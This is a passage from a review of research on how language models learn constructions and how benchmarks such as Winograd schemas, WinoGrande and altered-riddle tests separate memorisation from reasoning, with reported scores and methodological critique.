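Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Unpacking Let Alone* and also tested meaning. They removed every "let alone" from the training corpus, along with "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention". The models still learned most of the grammar. For example, they were right in 92% of cases about "let alone" needing a negative, as in "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red one", against 99% with the full corpus. But no version learned to tell from such a sentence which crate was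 heavier. Even with the full corpus, the models chose correctly 4.9% of the time, where chance was 25%. A model got credit only if it was right with the colours in both orders, so one that always favoured the same colour would score below chance. GPT-4.1 scored 94%.

The failure on meaning is confined to small models trained on little text. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on clearer scales, such as tiny and huge rocks. A few models with only about 400 million parameters scored above 90%. They also followed one larger model, Pythia-12B, through training and found that it learned the form long before the meaning.

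"Let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in the Pile, a training corpus. In a separate corpus, all 100 sampled uses of "let alone" were instances of the construction, but only 31 of 100 uses of "never mind" were. So even when the wording is fixed, counting the string can greatly overstate how often the construction appears in a model's training data.

### Adding examples of weak patterns

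The reverse experiment adds a pattern that a model handles badly. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained the smallest GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on 67 grammatical patterns. For each test item, the model had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. It scored below chance (50%) on nine patterns.

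For each of the nine patterns, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with synthetic documents that contained about 3,000 examples of the pattern. A control model got synthetic documents that did not target any pattern. Performance improved on eight of the nine patterns. The table shows the two largest gains and the one failure, with example sentences.

| Pattern | Original text | Untargeted documents | Targeted documents |
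|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the boy Ann likes has ever won", not "The boy only Ann likes has ever won" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| "It was himself that Tom blamed", not "It was himself that blamed Tom" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| "The girls who met Alice hurt themselves", not "… hurt herself" | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

For the second pattern, about 30 example sentences were enough to raise accuracy to 72.3%. Llama 3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores 49.6% on the same pattern. A low score can therefore reflect too few examples rather than an inability to learn the pattern. The gains for single patterns may be imprecise, since accuracy on the first pattern was higher with 0.01% of targeted text (41.9%) than with 0.1% (31.0%).

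This weakens the case that errors on the lookalike sentences reveal a basic limit of language models. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture may be partly responsible, but the same errors could arise because the training text has too few examples of the depictive. A direct test would add sentences like "I bought the apples fresh" to that text. The grammar results make it plausible that this would reduce the errors, but they come from one small model and do not concern meaning.

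### Learning where a pattern stops

More examples may not be enough if a model does not learn from absence. English speakers say "she made me laugh" but not "she laughed me". One theory is that children learn this because they keep hearing the first where the second would have served. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, tested the idea on small models trained on conversations with children. (The "entrenchment" of their title is a different idea from the dominance of one filling: that every ordinary use of a verb counts against an unusual one.)

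Wang and colleagues removed all sentences like "she made me laugh" for one verb at a time, and compared the effect with that of removing equally many other uses of the verb. If the theory held for these models, "she laughed me" should have become more likely. For most of the six verbs, it became less likely. They infer that the models treated the two patterns as similar, so that evidence for one supported the other. However, they had few sentences to remove, only 15 for "smile" and 99 for "laugh". Removing the pattern for all verbs at once had a weak effect in the expected direction.

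Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in a much larger model. English speakers avoid putting certain adjectives that begin with *a-* before a noun, so they say "the cat that was asleep" and not "the asleep cat". GPT-5.4 chose the position before the noun for 22.5% of these adjectives and for 95% of near-synonyms such as "sleeping". With invented adjectives the difference disappeared, and the model chose that position for 75% of words like "asneld" and 65% of words like "blelming". People in an earlier experiment still treated the two kinds of invented adjective differently, putting 62% of the first kind and 88% of the second before the noun, though they produced sentences while the model chose between them.

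GPT-5.4 could sort the invented adjectives into the right classes when asked, but it applied the restriction only to words it knew, as one would expect if it had learned the restriction word by word. By contrast, it extended a positive pattern to new words fairly well. Bonial and colleagues introduced a "glempkit" as a container, then asked whether sipping the glempkit sounded more natural than chipping an invented liquid. GPT-5.4 preferred sipping in 75% of such pairs, compared with 94% for people and 50% for guessing.

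## Winograd schemas and their paraphrases

In most of the tests so far, a model had to interpret a phrase or a sentence. In a Winograd schema, it has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The inventors of these schemas tried from the start to exclude answers that a program could get from word associations in text. Their best-known schema is this pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
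- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. People see this at once because they know that an object may not fit if it is too big or its container is too small. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.

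### What "google-proof" meant

The two sentences differ only in a "special word", here "big" or "small", that reverses the answer. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that chooses a noun using a cue that doesn't depend on the special word, such as which noun comes first or is nearest the pronoun, will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it will average 50%.

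The special word can still give the answer away. Levesque and colleagues rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" (or "carcinogenic") because pills cannot be pregnant. They also rejected a schema in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so "fast" or "slow", since people associate racecars with speed. They fixed this one by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a schema google-proof if access to a large body of English text would not help much in answering it, assuming that nobody had posted the answers on the web.

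This requirement ruled out some fixed expressions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a schema that was left out of the test. It began "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite" and ended in "foolish" or "worthless". "Foolish mistake" is much more common than "foolish book", so a program could have matched "foolish" to the mistakes without understanding the sentence.

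Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote both papers, and the later one concedes that the requirement was too vague to check. The requirement did not specify which texts to search, and Google's results vary between users and change over time.

### How the test fell

The standard version of the test has 273 items. In a 2016 competition, six programs tried a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions, and the best scored 58%. By November 2019, the language model RoBERTa had scored 90.1% on the 273 items, after training on about 40,000 similar items. People score between 92% and 97% in most studies.

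Researchers found that 37 of the Winograd schemas (13.6%) were not google-proof, because word associations were enough to solve them. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which people say more often of roofs than of trees. Another can be solved by recognising a familiar phrase. Joe has sold his house and bought another nearby, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". In 2021, Kocijan and colleagues searched Google and got a reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house".

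These 37 items explain little of the 90% score. A program that answered all of them correctly and guessed on the rest would average only 57%.

The assumption that the answers were not on the web also failed. The test's creators had published their schemas online, and AI articles have cited the trophy example hundreds of times. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites later searches that found 58.2% of the items in RedPajama, an open re-creation of the training data for Meta's first Llama models, and about 30% in the Pile. These figures do not show how many answers the models had seen, because a copied sentence may include "it" without showing which noun it stands for.

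### How WinoGrande filtered out associations

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to build a larger test without such cues. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Three other workers checked each question. A question stayed in the test if most of them answered it correctly, they agreed that one option was clearly better, and the words near the blank did not reveal the answer. This left about 53,000 questions.

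The researchers then used a program called AfLite to look for patterns that the workers had missed:

1. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded, and used it to convert each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 simple classifiers to predict the correct option from those numbers. Each classifier learned from a random 10,000 questions and was then tried on the others.
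3. For each question, they calculated how often the classifiers that had not trained on it predicted its answer. They removed the 500 most predictable questions, or fewer if fewer than 500 reached 75%.
4. They repeated the last two steps until a round removed fewer than 500 questions.

In one question that AfLite removed, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak. A classifier can learn from other questions that a negative word like "weak" tends to describe the person presented less favourably, and then choose William without using any knowledge of climbing.

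The final test had 12,282 questions. People answered 94.0% correctly and the best model 79.1%. Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained models on only the words around and after the blank, such as "because the ___ is too large". These models scored 50–52%, so the words near the blank were rarely enough to answer the question.

AfLite was less suited to finding a familiar phrase that helps with only one question, because its classifiers look for patterns that many questions share. It could catch such a question if RoBERTa's embeddings already indicated the right answer, but it would then also remove questions that RoBERTa had answered by reasoning.

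Some word associations remained in the dataset. Kocijan and colleagues found a question that asks which of two patients, one with bipolar disorder and one with anxiety, had terrible nerves, and "anxiety" and "nerves" often occur together. They also found that AfLite had often removed only one question of a pair. By their count, 56% of the remaining questions had no partner, though Sakaguchi and colleagues put the figure at about a third. Questions without partners lose the protection of pairing, which makes a cue unrelated to the special word help on one sentence and hurt on the other.

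### Rewording the questions

To test whether models would score as well on reworded questions, Gevers and colleagues used the 1,267 questions in WinoGrande's validation set, whose answers are public. Five language models drafted paraphrases with the blank at the end. The researchers chose the best draft for each question and corrected 433 of them by hand. They removed 82 questions because the originals were flawed and excluded another 22 doubtful ones from the experiments.

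All 18 open models tested, the newest from 2024, scored between 1 and 12 percentage points lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. The first column of figures below shows some of these results, with the original score first. The other two columns come from a later check on memorisation.

| Model | WinoGrande validation set | WinoGrande test set (100 questions) | Winograd schemas (100 items) |
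|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% → 58% | 74% → 54% | 86% → 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| OPT 6.7B | 66% → 54% | 52% → 56% | 82% → 56% |
| Llama 1 65B | 77% → 67% | 79% → 69% | 91% → 68% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |
| Average of all 18 models | 67.8% → 58.4% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 82.1% → 57.9% |

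Gevers and colleagues note that removing questions makes the comparison imperfect. But even if Llama 2 70B had answered all 104 omitted questions correctly in the original, leaving them out would lower its original score only from 78% to 76%, which is still higher than the 70% it scored on the paraphrases.

The researchers conclude that WinoGrande overestimates models' reasoning, and that the models rely on memorisation or on cues in the dataset. The scores alone do not establish this, because they also changed how they scored the answers.

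### A different way of scoring

The models did not write out an answer. For each original question, Gevers and colleagues put each option in the blank and calculated how probable the model found the words that followed. For the trophy, they would compare the probability of "is too large" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". If *b* is the text before the blank, *a* the text after it and *o* an option, the score is

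score(*o*) = log *p*(*a* | *b*, *o*)

A paraphrase with the blank at the end might read "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase, and the one that is too large is the ___". Nothing follows the blank, so they scored the option itself:

score(*o*) = log *p*(*o* | *b*′)

where *b*′ is the reworded text. The option with the higher score counts as the model's answer in both cases.

The first method scores both options on the same words, "is too large". The second compares the probabilities of two different words or phrases, so an option can score higher because it is shorter or more common. For example, one WinoGrande question offers "baby bottle" and "toy". The score is the sum of the log probabilities of an option's tokens, and each extra token can only lower it, which puts "baby bottle" at a disadvantage.

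There is some evidence that this matters. Gevers and colleagues say they used the first method on the original questions partly because it had previously been found to work better than scoring the whole sentence. A whole-sentence score includes the probability of the option itself, so including that probability had lowered accuracy even though the wording stayed the same.

Gevers and colleagues give a reasonable argument for the new scoring method. With the blank at the end, the model reads the whole text before choosing, and the score directly measures its preference between the options. But they acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall came from the wording and how much from the scoring. They plan a third version with new wording that lets the blank stay in the middle, so that they can use the original scoring method.

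One model's results also suggest that the way a test is set up can affect scores more than paraphrasing does. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original questions, below the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. Its developers had reported 83.7% for the 27B model. That difference of nearly 18 points is larger than any drop from paraphrasing on the validation set.

### Rewording without moving the blank

In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) found little connection between WinoGrande accuracy and how often an item's n-grams occur in the training corpus. They also tested a simpler kind of rewording, replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms from a dictionary while keeping the word order. Pythia 6.9B's accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 60.7% to 56.4%. In *WinoWhat*, the same model's accuracy fell about twice as far, from 61% to 52%.

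The smaller fall is to be expected if the position of the blank and the scoring method caused part of the fall in *WinoWhat*. But the two kinds of rewording also differ in other ways, so the difference between the falls does not measure the effect of scoring.

The synonym test does not isolate recall either. Replacing words with synonyms also lowered Pythia 6.9B's accuracy from 94% to 82% on a grammar test of whether a model prefers phrases like "this cat" to phrases like "these cat". The rule is the same for common and rare nouns, so a model that knows it should not need to have memorised the phrase. The synonyms were generally rarer than the words they replaced, and some probably did not suit the sentence. A language model judged that 95% of a sample of the altered sentences kept their meaning, but such sentences can still be awkward.

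### Looking for leaked questions

To find out whether memorisation caused the fall, Gevers and colleagues searched two training corpora for whole validation questions. They found none in the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and 22 in RedPajama, which they treated as the training data of Llama 1. Each of the 22 appeared once, in an academic paper.

The Pythia result is good evidence that a model can do worse on paraphrases without having seen the original questions. Pythia 12B's score fell by 11 points on the validation set, although the Pile contained no exact copy of any question. Gevers and colleagues point out that the search could have missed reworded copies, but there is no sign that these were common enough to explain the fall.

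The Llama 1 result is weaker. The four models did not do significantly better on the 22 questions in RedPajama than on the rest (*p* between 0.054 and 0.267). With so few questions, only a large advantage would have been significant. A model with the 77% accuracy of Llama 1 65B would have needed about 21 of the 22 right. A single copy of a question may also be too little for a model to memorise it.

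### Seen and unseen questions

The researchers then paraphrased two samples of 100 items each. One came from the original Winograd schemas, many of which are in training corpora. The other came from the WinoGrande test set, whose answers are private, so the researchers labelled those questions themselves. If the models had memorised the schemas, paraphrasing should lower their scores on the schemas more than on the WinoGrande questions.

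Because scores fell on both samples, Gevers and colleagues infer that factors other than memorisation are at work, and they conclude that memorisation has a minimal effect on WinoGrande scores. But the average fall was 24 points on the schemas and only 9 on the WinoGrande test questions, as the table above shows, and all 18 models' scores fell further on the schemas. Gevers and colleagues note that they would expect this larger fall if models had seen the schemas in training.

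The fall of about 9 points on questions that the models had presumably not seen is a rough estimate of how much the new format and scoring lowered results. The fall on the schemas was 15 points larger, and that difference could come from recall. So the experiment supports a minimal role for leaked questions in WinoGrande, but not for memorisation in the original Winograd test.

Scores on the schemas may also have fallen further because the schemas were easier to begin with. Experts wrote them, while AfLite had removed the most predictable WinoGrande questions. If most models can score only about 58% in the new format, whatever the questions, the set with the highest original score will fall the most. This is a concern for the weaker models, but it explains less about Llama 2 70B, which scored 70% on the paraphrased WinoGrande questions and only 66% on the paraphrased schemas. If the schemas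 were easier for reasons that rewording doesn't remove, the model should have scored higher on them than on WinoGrande. However, with 100 items in each sample, a four-point difference could be due to chance.

The amount of leaked text does not clearly predict the size of the fall either. RedPajama contains nearly twice as many of the schemas as the Pile, yet average scores on the schemas fell by 25 points for the Llama 1 models and 24 for the Pythia models. Pythia's paraphrase scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not have fallen much further.

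Comparing leaked and unleaked schemas within the original test would be more informative. About 58% of the schemas are in RedPajama, which gives two large groups with the same authors and format. If Llama 1 had memorised the leaked schemas, paraphrasing should lower its accuracy more on those than on the others. Gevers and colleagues compared leaked and unleaked items only for WinoGrande, where the leaked group had 22 questions.

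### Familiar phrases inside new questions

A search for whole questions would miss a familiar phrase such as "moving out of his old house", as with the item about Tom and the silver lining. The WinoGrande test set is "unseen" only in the sense that its questions and answers are probably not in the corpus. Its questions may still contain familiar phrases, so comparing it with the original schemas tests for leaked items but not for memorised expressions.

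Paraphrasing may not remove such phrases. Suppose someone rewrote Joe's item in the style of *WinoWhat*, so that it ended "on Thursday he will be moving out of his ___", with the options "old house" and "new house". The correct option would complete the familiar phrase exactly. A model that relied on the phrase might do better on the paraphrase than on the original, where the phrase never appears in full. Equal scores before and after paraphrasing are therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless the tester has checked that the paraphrases removed the familiar wording.

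### When people would change their answer too

A paraphrase can also make a question harder for a solver who has memorised nothing. Winograd's own example was "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People take "they" to mean the councilmen. Kocijan and colleagues discuss a version that reorders the same facts: "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence." Readers of this version generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, a change that recall does not explain.

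*WinoWhat* avoids this problem because its questions have a blank in place of the pronoun. But putting the blank at the end produced many sentences like "the one that is too large is the …", and Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that some are less natural than the originals. Three of the researchers rated a sample of 100 paraphrases, and all three accepted 85. They checked the grammar and the position of the blank, but not whether the answer was still obvious.

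Gevers and colleagues argue that a robust model should cope with slightly unnatural sentences. That is reasonable, but a model's failure to cope doesn't show that it memorised the originals. Testing people on both versions would show how much harder the paraphrases are. If people also lost about nine points on WinoGrande, little of the drop in model scores would be left to attribute to recall.

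## Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, the solver only has to count three days from Friday. A model that still answers that the horse is named Friday has probably recalled the original riddle.

The second version is an altered item for which the memorised answer is usually wrong, so the tester can recognise when a model gives that answer.

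### Thirty riddles and their altered versions

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer is enough. The cowboy in their test arrives on Sunday and stays one night, but the item works the same way. In another pair, "What is full of holes and can still hold water?" (a sponge) is changed to ask about something that is *not* full of holes (a bucket, for example). In a third, six people each take one of six eggs, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket too. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

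The researchers gave each of the 60 items to nine models ten times, each time in a separate conversation, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model scored the 5,400 responses, and it agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 240. The researchers also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University. Each person answered three riddles and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

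The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick or an unusual reading. People more often made the opposite mistake of taking the question literally, which accounted for 57.6% of their errors on real riddles.

### How memory of a riddle affects the altered version

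To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and told it to continue the text word for word. The idiom studies used the same completion test on shorter texts. In a pilot, the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle. After the first 60%, most of the remaining text was a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess without knowing the riddle.

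Each continuation received a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words it shared with the original, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as nearly word for word. All nine models scored at least 0.8 on a riddle about an echo that speaks without a mouth, but none did on some of the other riddles.

| Solver | Riddles reproduced nearly word for word | Correct on riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
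|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 30 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 of 30 | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 of 30 | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 of 30 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9 of 30 | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 of 30 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 30 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 30 | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1 of 30 | 73.5% | 50.7% |
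| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them. This is weak evidence that they solved them by recall, because a more capable model may both memorise more text and reason better. Fascendini and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis to test whether a model did better or worse on the riddles it remembered best, after allowing for differences in overall accuracy between models and between riddles.

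They report the results as odds ratios, where the odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. When a model's completion score for a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. At these ratios, an 85% chance of solving a riddle would rise to 89%, and a 50% chance of solving the altered version would fall to 43%.

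This is the study's strongest evidence of recall, because harder items or awkward wording would not explain why models do worse on the altered versions of the riddles they remember best. The effects are moderate, however, and less certain than the reported intervals suggest (1.10 to 1.84 for the riddles and 0.64 to 0.90 for the altered versions). This is because a model's ten answers to the same item tend to agree, and the analysis does not appear to allow for that.

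A model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version instead of repeating the memorised answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it solved 86% of the altered versions, compared with 35% for Claude.

### Limits of the comparison

Some items have more than one defensible answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item, but after reading the responses they added alternatives that also worked. For the altered cowboy, they accepted that his horse's name is Sunday and that he left on a Monday. A model could therefore recall the trick and still get credit, so 50.7% may overstate the models' ability. The main result does not depend on the extra answers, since the models also did much worse on altered riddles under the original rule. The change mattered more for people, who scored 36.7% on real riddles without the alternatives.

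The human scores are not fully comparable with the models' scores. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but not from models that had memorised it, so the scores of 84.9% and 50.5% do not show that models are better than people at working out an unfamiliar riddle. On the altered versions, people may have had an advantage. They saw both kinds of item in one session, which could have alerted them that some had no trick, while the models saw each item alone.

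The wording may also mislead a solver who has not memorised the original riddles. Many of the altered versions still end with "How is this possible?", which people normally ask only when something seems impossible. A solver could therefore reasonably look for a catch, although most people in the experiment gave the literal answer.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out long working before it answers. The results may not apply to the same models with it switched on.

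### Stored text or riddle form

A model could give a trick answer to an altered riddle because it memorised the original and recalled its answer. It could also have learned from thousands of riddles that questions in this style usually have a trick, and then invented one, which would not be recall of a fixed expression.

A model's wrong answer can help show whether it recalled the original riddle or responded to the style of a riddle. The answer to the riddle that begins "Feed me I live, give me water I die" is fire. In the altered version, water makes the thing thrive, so the answer is a plant or another living thing. A model that answers "fire" has almost certainly recalled the original, since water does not make a fire thrive. A model that gives some other far-fetched answer is more likely responding to the style. Fascendini and colleagues recorded whether each answer used a trick, but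 their category of "inventive" answers includes both kinds of error. The odds ratio of 0.76 suggests that recall caused some of the errors, but not how many.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did check for copied solutions. They made small edits to 97 well-known logic puzzles so that the answers were obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

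In the original riddle, the chameleons cannot all end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must start as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3. Malek and colleagues changed 13 to 15, so that the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

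Human annotators then marked any material in the models' solutions that came from the original puzzle and did not belong in the new one. OpenAI's o1 got 39 of the 97 edited puzzles wrong. In 22 of those, its solution matched the original one almost exactly, and in another 10 it contained other material from the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 wrong, with 20 solutions that matched almost exactly and 10 that contained other original material. Most of these errors therefore involved recall of a particular puzzle, which a general expectation of difficulty would not explain.

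Recalled material also appeared in correct answers. For the edited chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but its argument was adapted from the original proof and did not show how the chameleons could all become one colour. A tester who scored only the final answer would have missed this.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the edited puzzles in a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. If a model fails the chameleon version but solves the football version, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar wording must have interfered. All nine models in this comparison did better with the new setting. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, from 75% to 80%.

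Many errors remained even without the familiar wording. On the edited puzzles, o1 scored 27 points below its 77% on the originals, and the new setting recovered only 9 of those points. Some of the remaining errors may come from recall, because a model could recognise the chameleon puzzle behind the story about football fans. The models may also have misunderstood some of the rewritten puzzles, most of which o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had drafted for the researchers to check.

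A test of riddle style alone would use questions that are worded like riddles but have no trick and aren't based on a known riddle. For example: "A woman carries two full buckets up a hill, and both are still full at the top. How is this possible?" A model that invents a trick instead of answering that she didn't spill anything is responding to the form of the question.

A similar error occurs in medicine, where a model can learn that some symptoms usually indicate a particular disease without memorising any single case. *MedEinst* (2026) tests models on clinical cases with subtle evidence against the expected diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed ordinary cases better than less capable models, but it gave the expected but wrong diagnosis more often, at a rate of 60.9%. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it no longer fits.

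### Several changes to each puzzle

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of only 25 puzzles. They took most of the puzzles from Wikipedia, forums and collections of brainteasers, then changed numbers or conditions by hand so that the answer would differ. They tested six commercial models and five smaller open ones. The leading models were close to perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, the commercial models scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3), and the open models between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B).

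In one of the originals, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they cannot collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

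That is the answer to the original puzzle, but the altered sentence is also poor English, since a direction that is already given can't be picked at random. One model's response included a note that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had detected the odd wording and treated it as a mistake rather than overlooking it.

Another item gives clearer evidence of recall. The original riddle asks which of three rooms is safest. The answer is the one with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. The altered version changes three years to three days. A model still chose that room and explained that the lions would be dead or too weak to attack after three days, an explanation that makes sense only for the original riddle.

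Other altered puzzles require a new trick, so a wrong answer may only mean that the puzzle is hard. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The original answer is that the river is frozen. The altered version adds that the day is hot, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues marked a response correct only if it meant the same as their own answer, even if another explanation was plausible. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended items to limit the possible answers, for instance by asking whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald.

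The overall scores therefore combine the effects of recall, puzzle difficulty and disagreement with the answer key. They are also less precise than scores from 149 independent items would be, because a model may fail several versions of the same puzzle for the same reason.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to reduce the errors with a stricter prompt. They told the models to read the problem twice and check their answers, and prohibited memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. The open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points, but the best of them still solved only 56.4% of the altered puzzles.

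### Is the model correcting a typo?

Someone who asks an odd version of a famous riddle may have misremembered it, and it can be helpful to answer the question they probably meant. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors come from assuming that the user made such a mistake. Their dataset, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level, and 57 pairs of questions about images.

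Seventeen people collected the problems and altered them under three rules. Each new problem had to require a different solution method, not just different numbers. It also had to have only one reasonable answer and look as similar to the original as possible. Six moderators shared the work of checking the pairs.

One original problem asks how long a boat takes to return after sailing downstream for 8 hours in a 3 km/h current, given that it travels at 15 km/h in still water. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km, then returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat *drifts* downstream. It moves only as fast as the current and covers 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still answered 12 hours. It made the same mistake when the boat was "floating", but detected the difference when the problem used both words.

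Yan and colleagues gave each text problem to each model five times. Scores were on average 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. o1's score fell from 86.1% to 29.9%, and that of DeepSeek-R1, another model trained to reason at length, fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Many of the failures were consistent, with o1 failing all five attempts on 57% of the altered problems.

To test the typo explanation, the researchers told the models that the problem contained no errors and that they should follow its literal meaning. This instruction raised o1's score on altered problems to 41.0% and GPT-4.5's from 26.6% to 37.2%. Correcting supposed mistakes may therefore explain some of the errors, but the average fall was still 47 points. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, partly because the model became too strict about wording.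 For example, its answer to a question about whether a coin game was fair was that the problem did not define "fair".

The altered problems also interfered with the marking, which was done by a model. Yan and colleagues had to instruct it firmly not to question the answer key, because otherwise it would dispute the problem instead of marking the response.

Examples helped to a similar extent. Showing a model the original problem and its solution raised the score on the altered version by about 5 points on average, or 13 points if the researchers also added the instruction to read literally. Showing it five other altered problems with their solutions raised the score by about 10 points. o1 achieved the best result, 49.4%, when given the original problem, its solution and the instruction.

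Another possible explanation is that models treat every problem as solvable. Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance. No model in the main comparison identified more than 14% of these as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 identified 3%. Nearly all exercises in books and homework can be solved, so a model could make this error without recalling any particular puzzle.

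However, these items explain little of the overall fall. Without them, o1's score on altered problems would rise from 30% to about 34%. Its score on the matching originals would be at least 82%, a lower bound that assumes it solved all 32 of the originals left out. Human scores on the same problems would be a useful check, since people also fall for trick questions, but the main results do not include any.

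The image questions produced the same pattern. Many of the originals show famous optical illusions, and the altered versions ask about something the illusion does not affect. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the altered versions. OpenAI's models often named the illusion in their answers, while Claude models usually did not, and their scores fell by less.

### Does extended reasoning close the gap?

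Extended reasoning could give a model time to notice that a riddle has changed. The cleanest test is to run one model on the same altered items with and without extended reasoning. The table includes two such comparisons from RoR-Bench. The others compare different models from the same company. All scores are for altered items only.

| Test | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | Same model? |
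|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25.1% | Yes |
| RoR-Bench | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 21.4% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.8% | Yes |
| PHANTOM RECALL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 54.4% | No |
| PHANTOM RECALL | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.4% | No |
| PHANTOM RECALL | GPT-4o, 29.5% | o3, 59.7% | No |
| Malek and colleagues' edited puzzles | GPT-4o, 19.6% | o3, 74.2% | No |

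In RoR-Bench, extended reasoning made almost no difference to scores on the altered problems. It raised scores on the originals, from 73.7% to 81.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the gap between the two versions grew.

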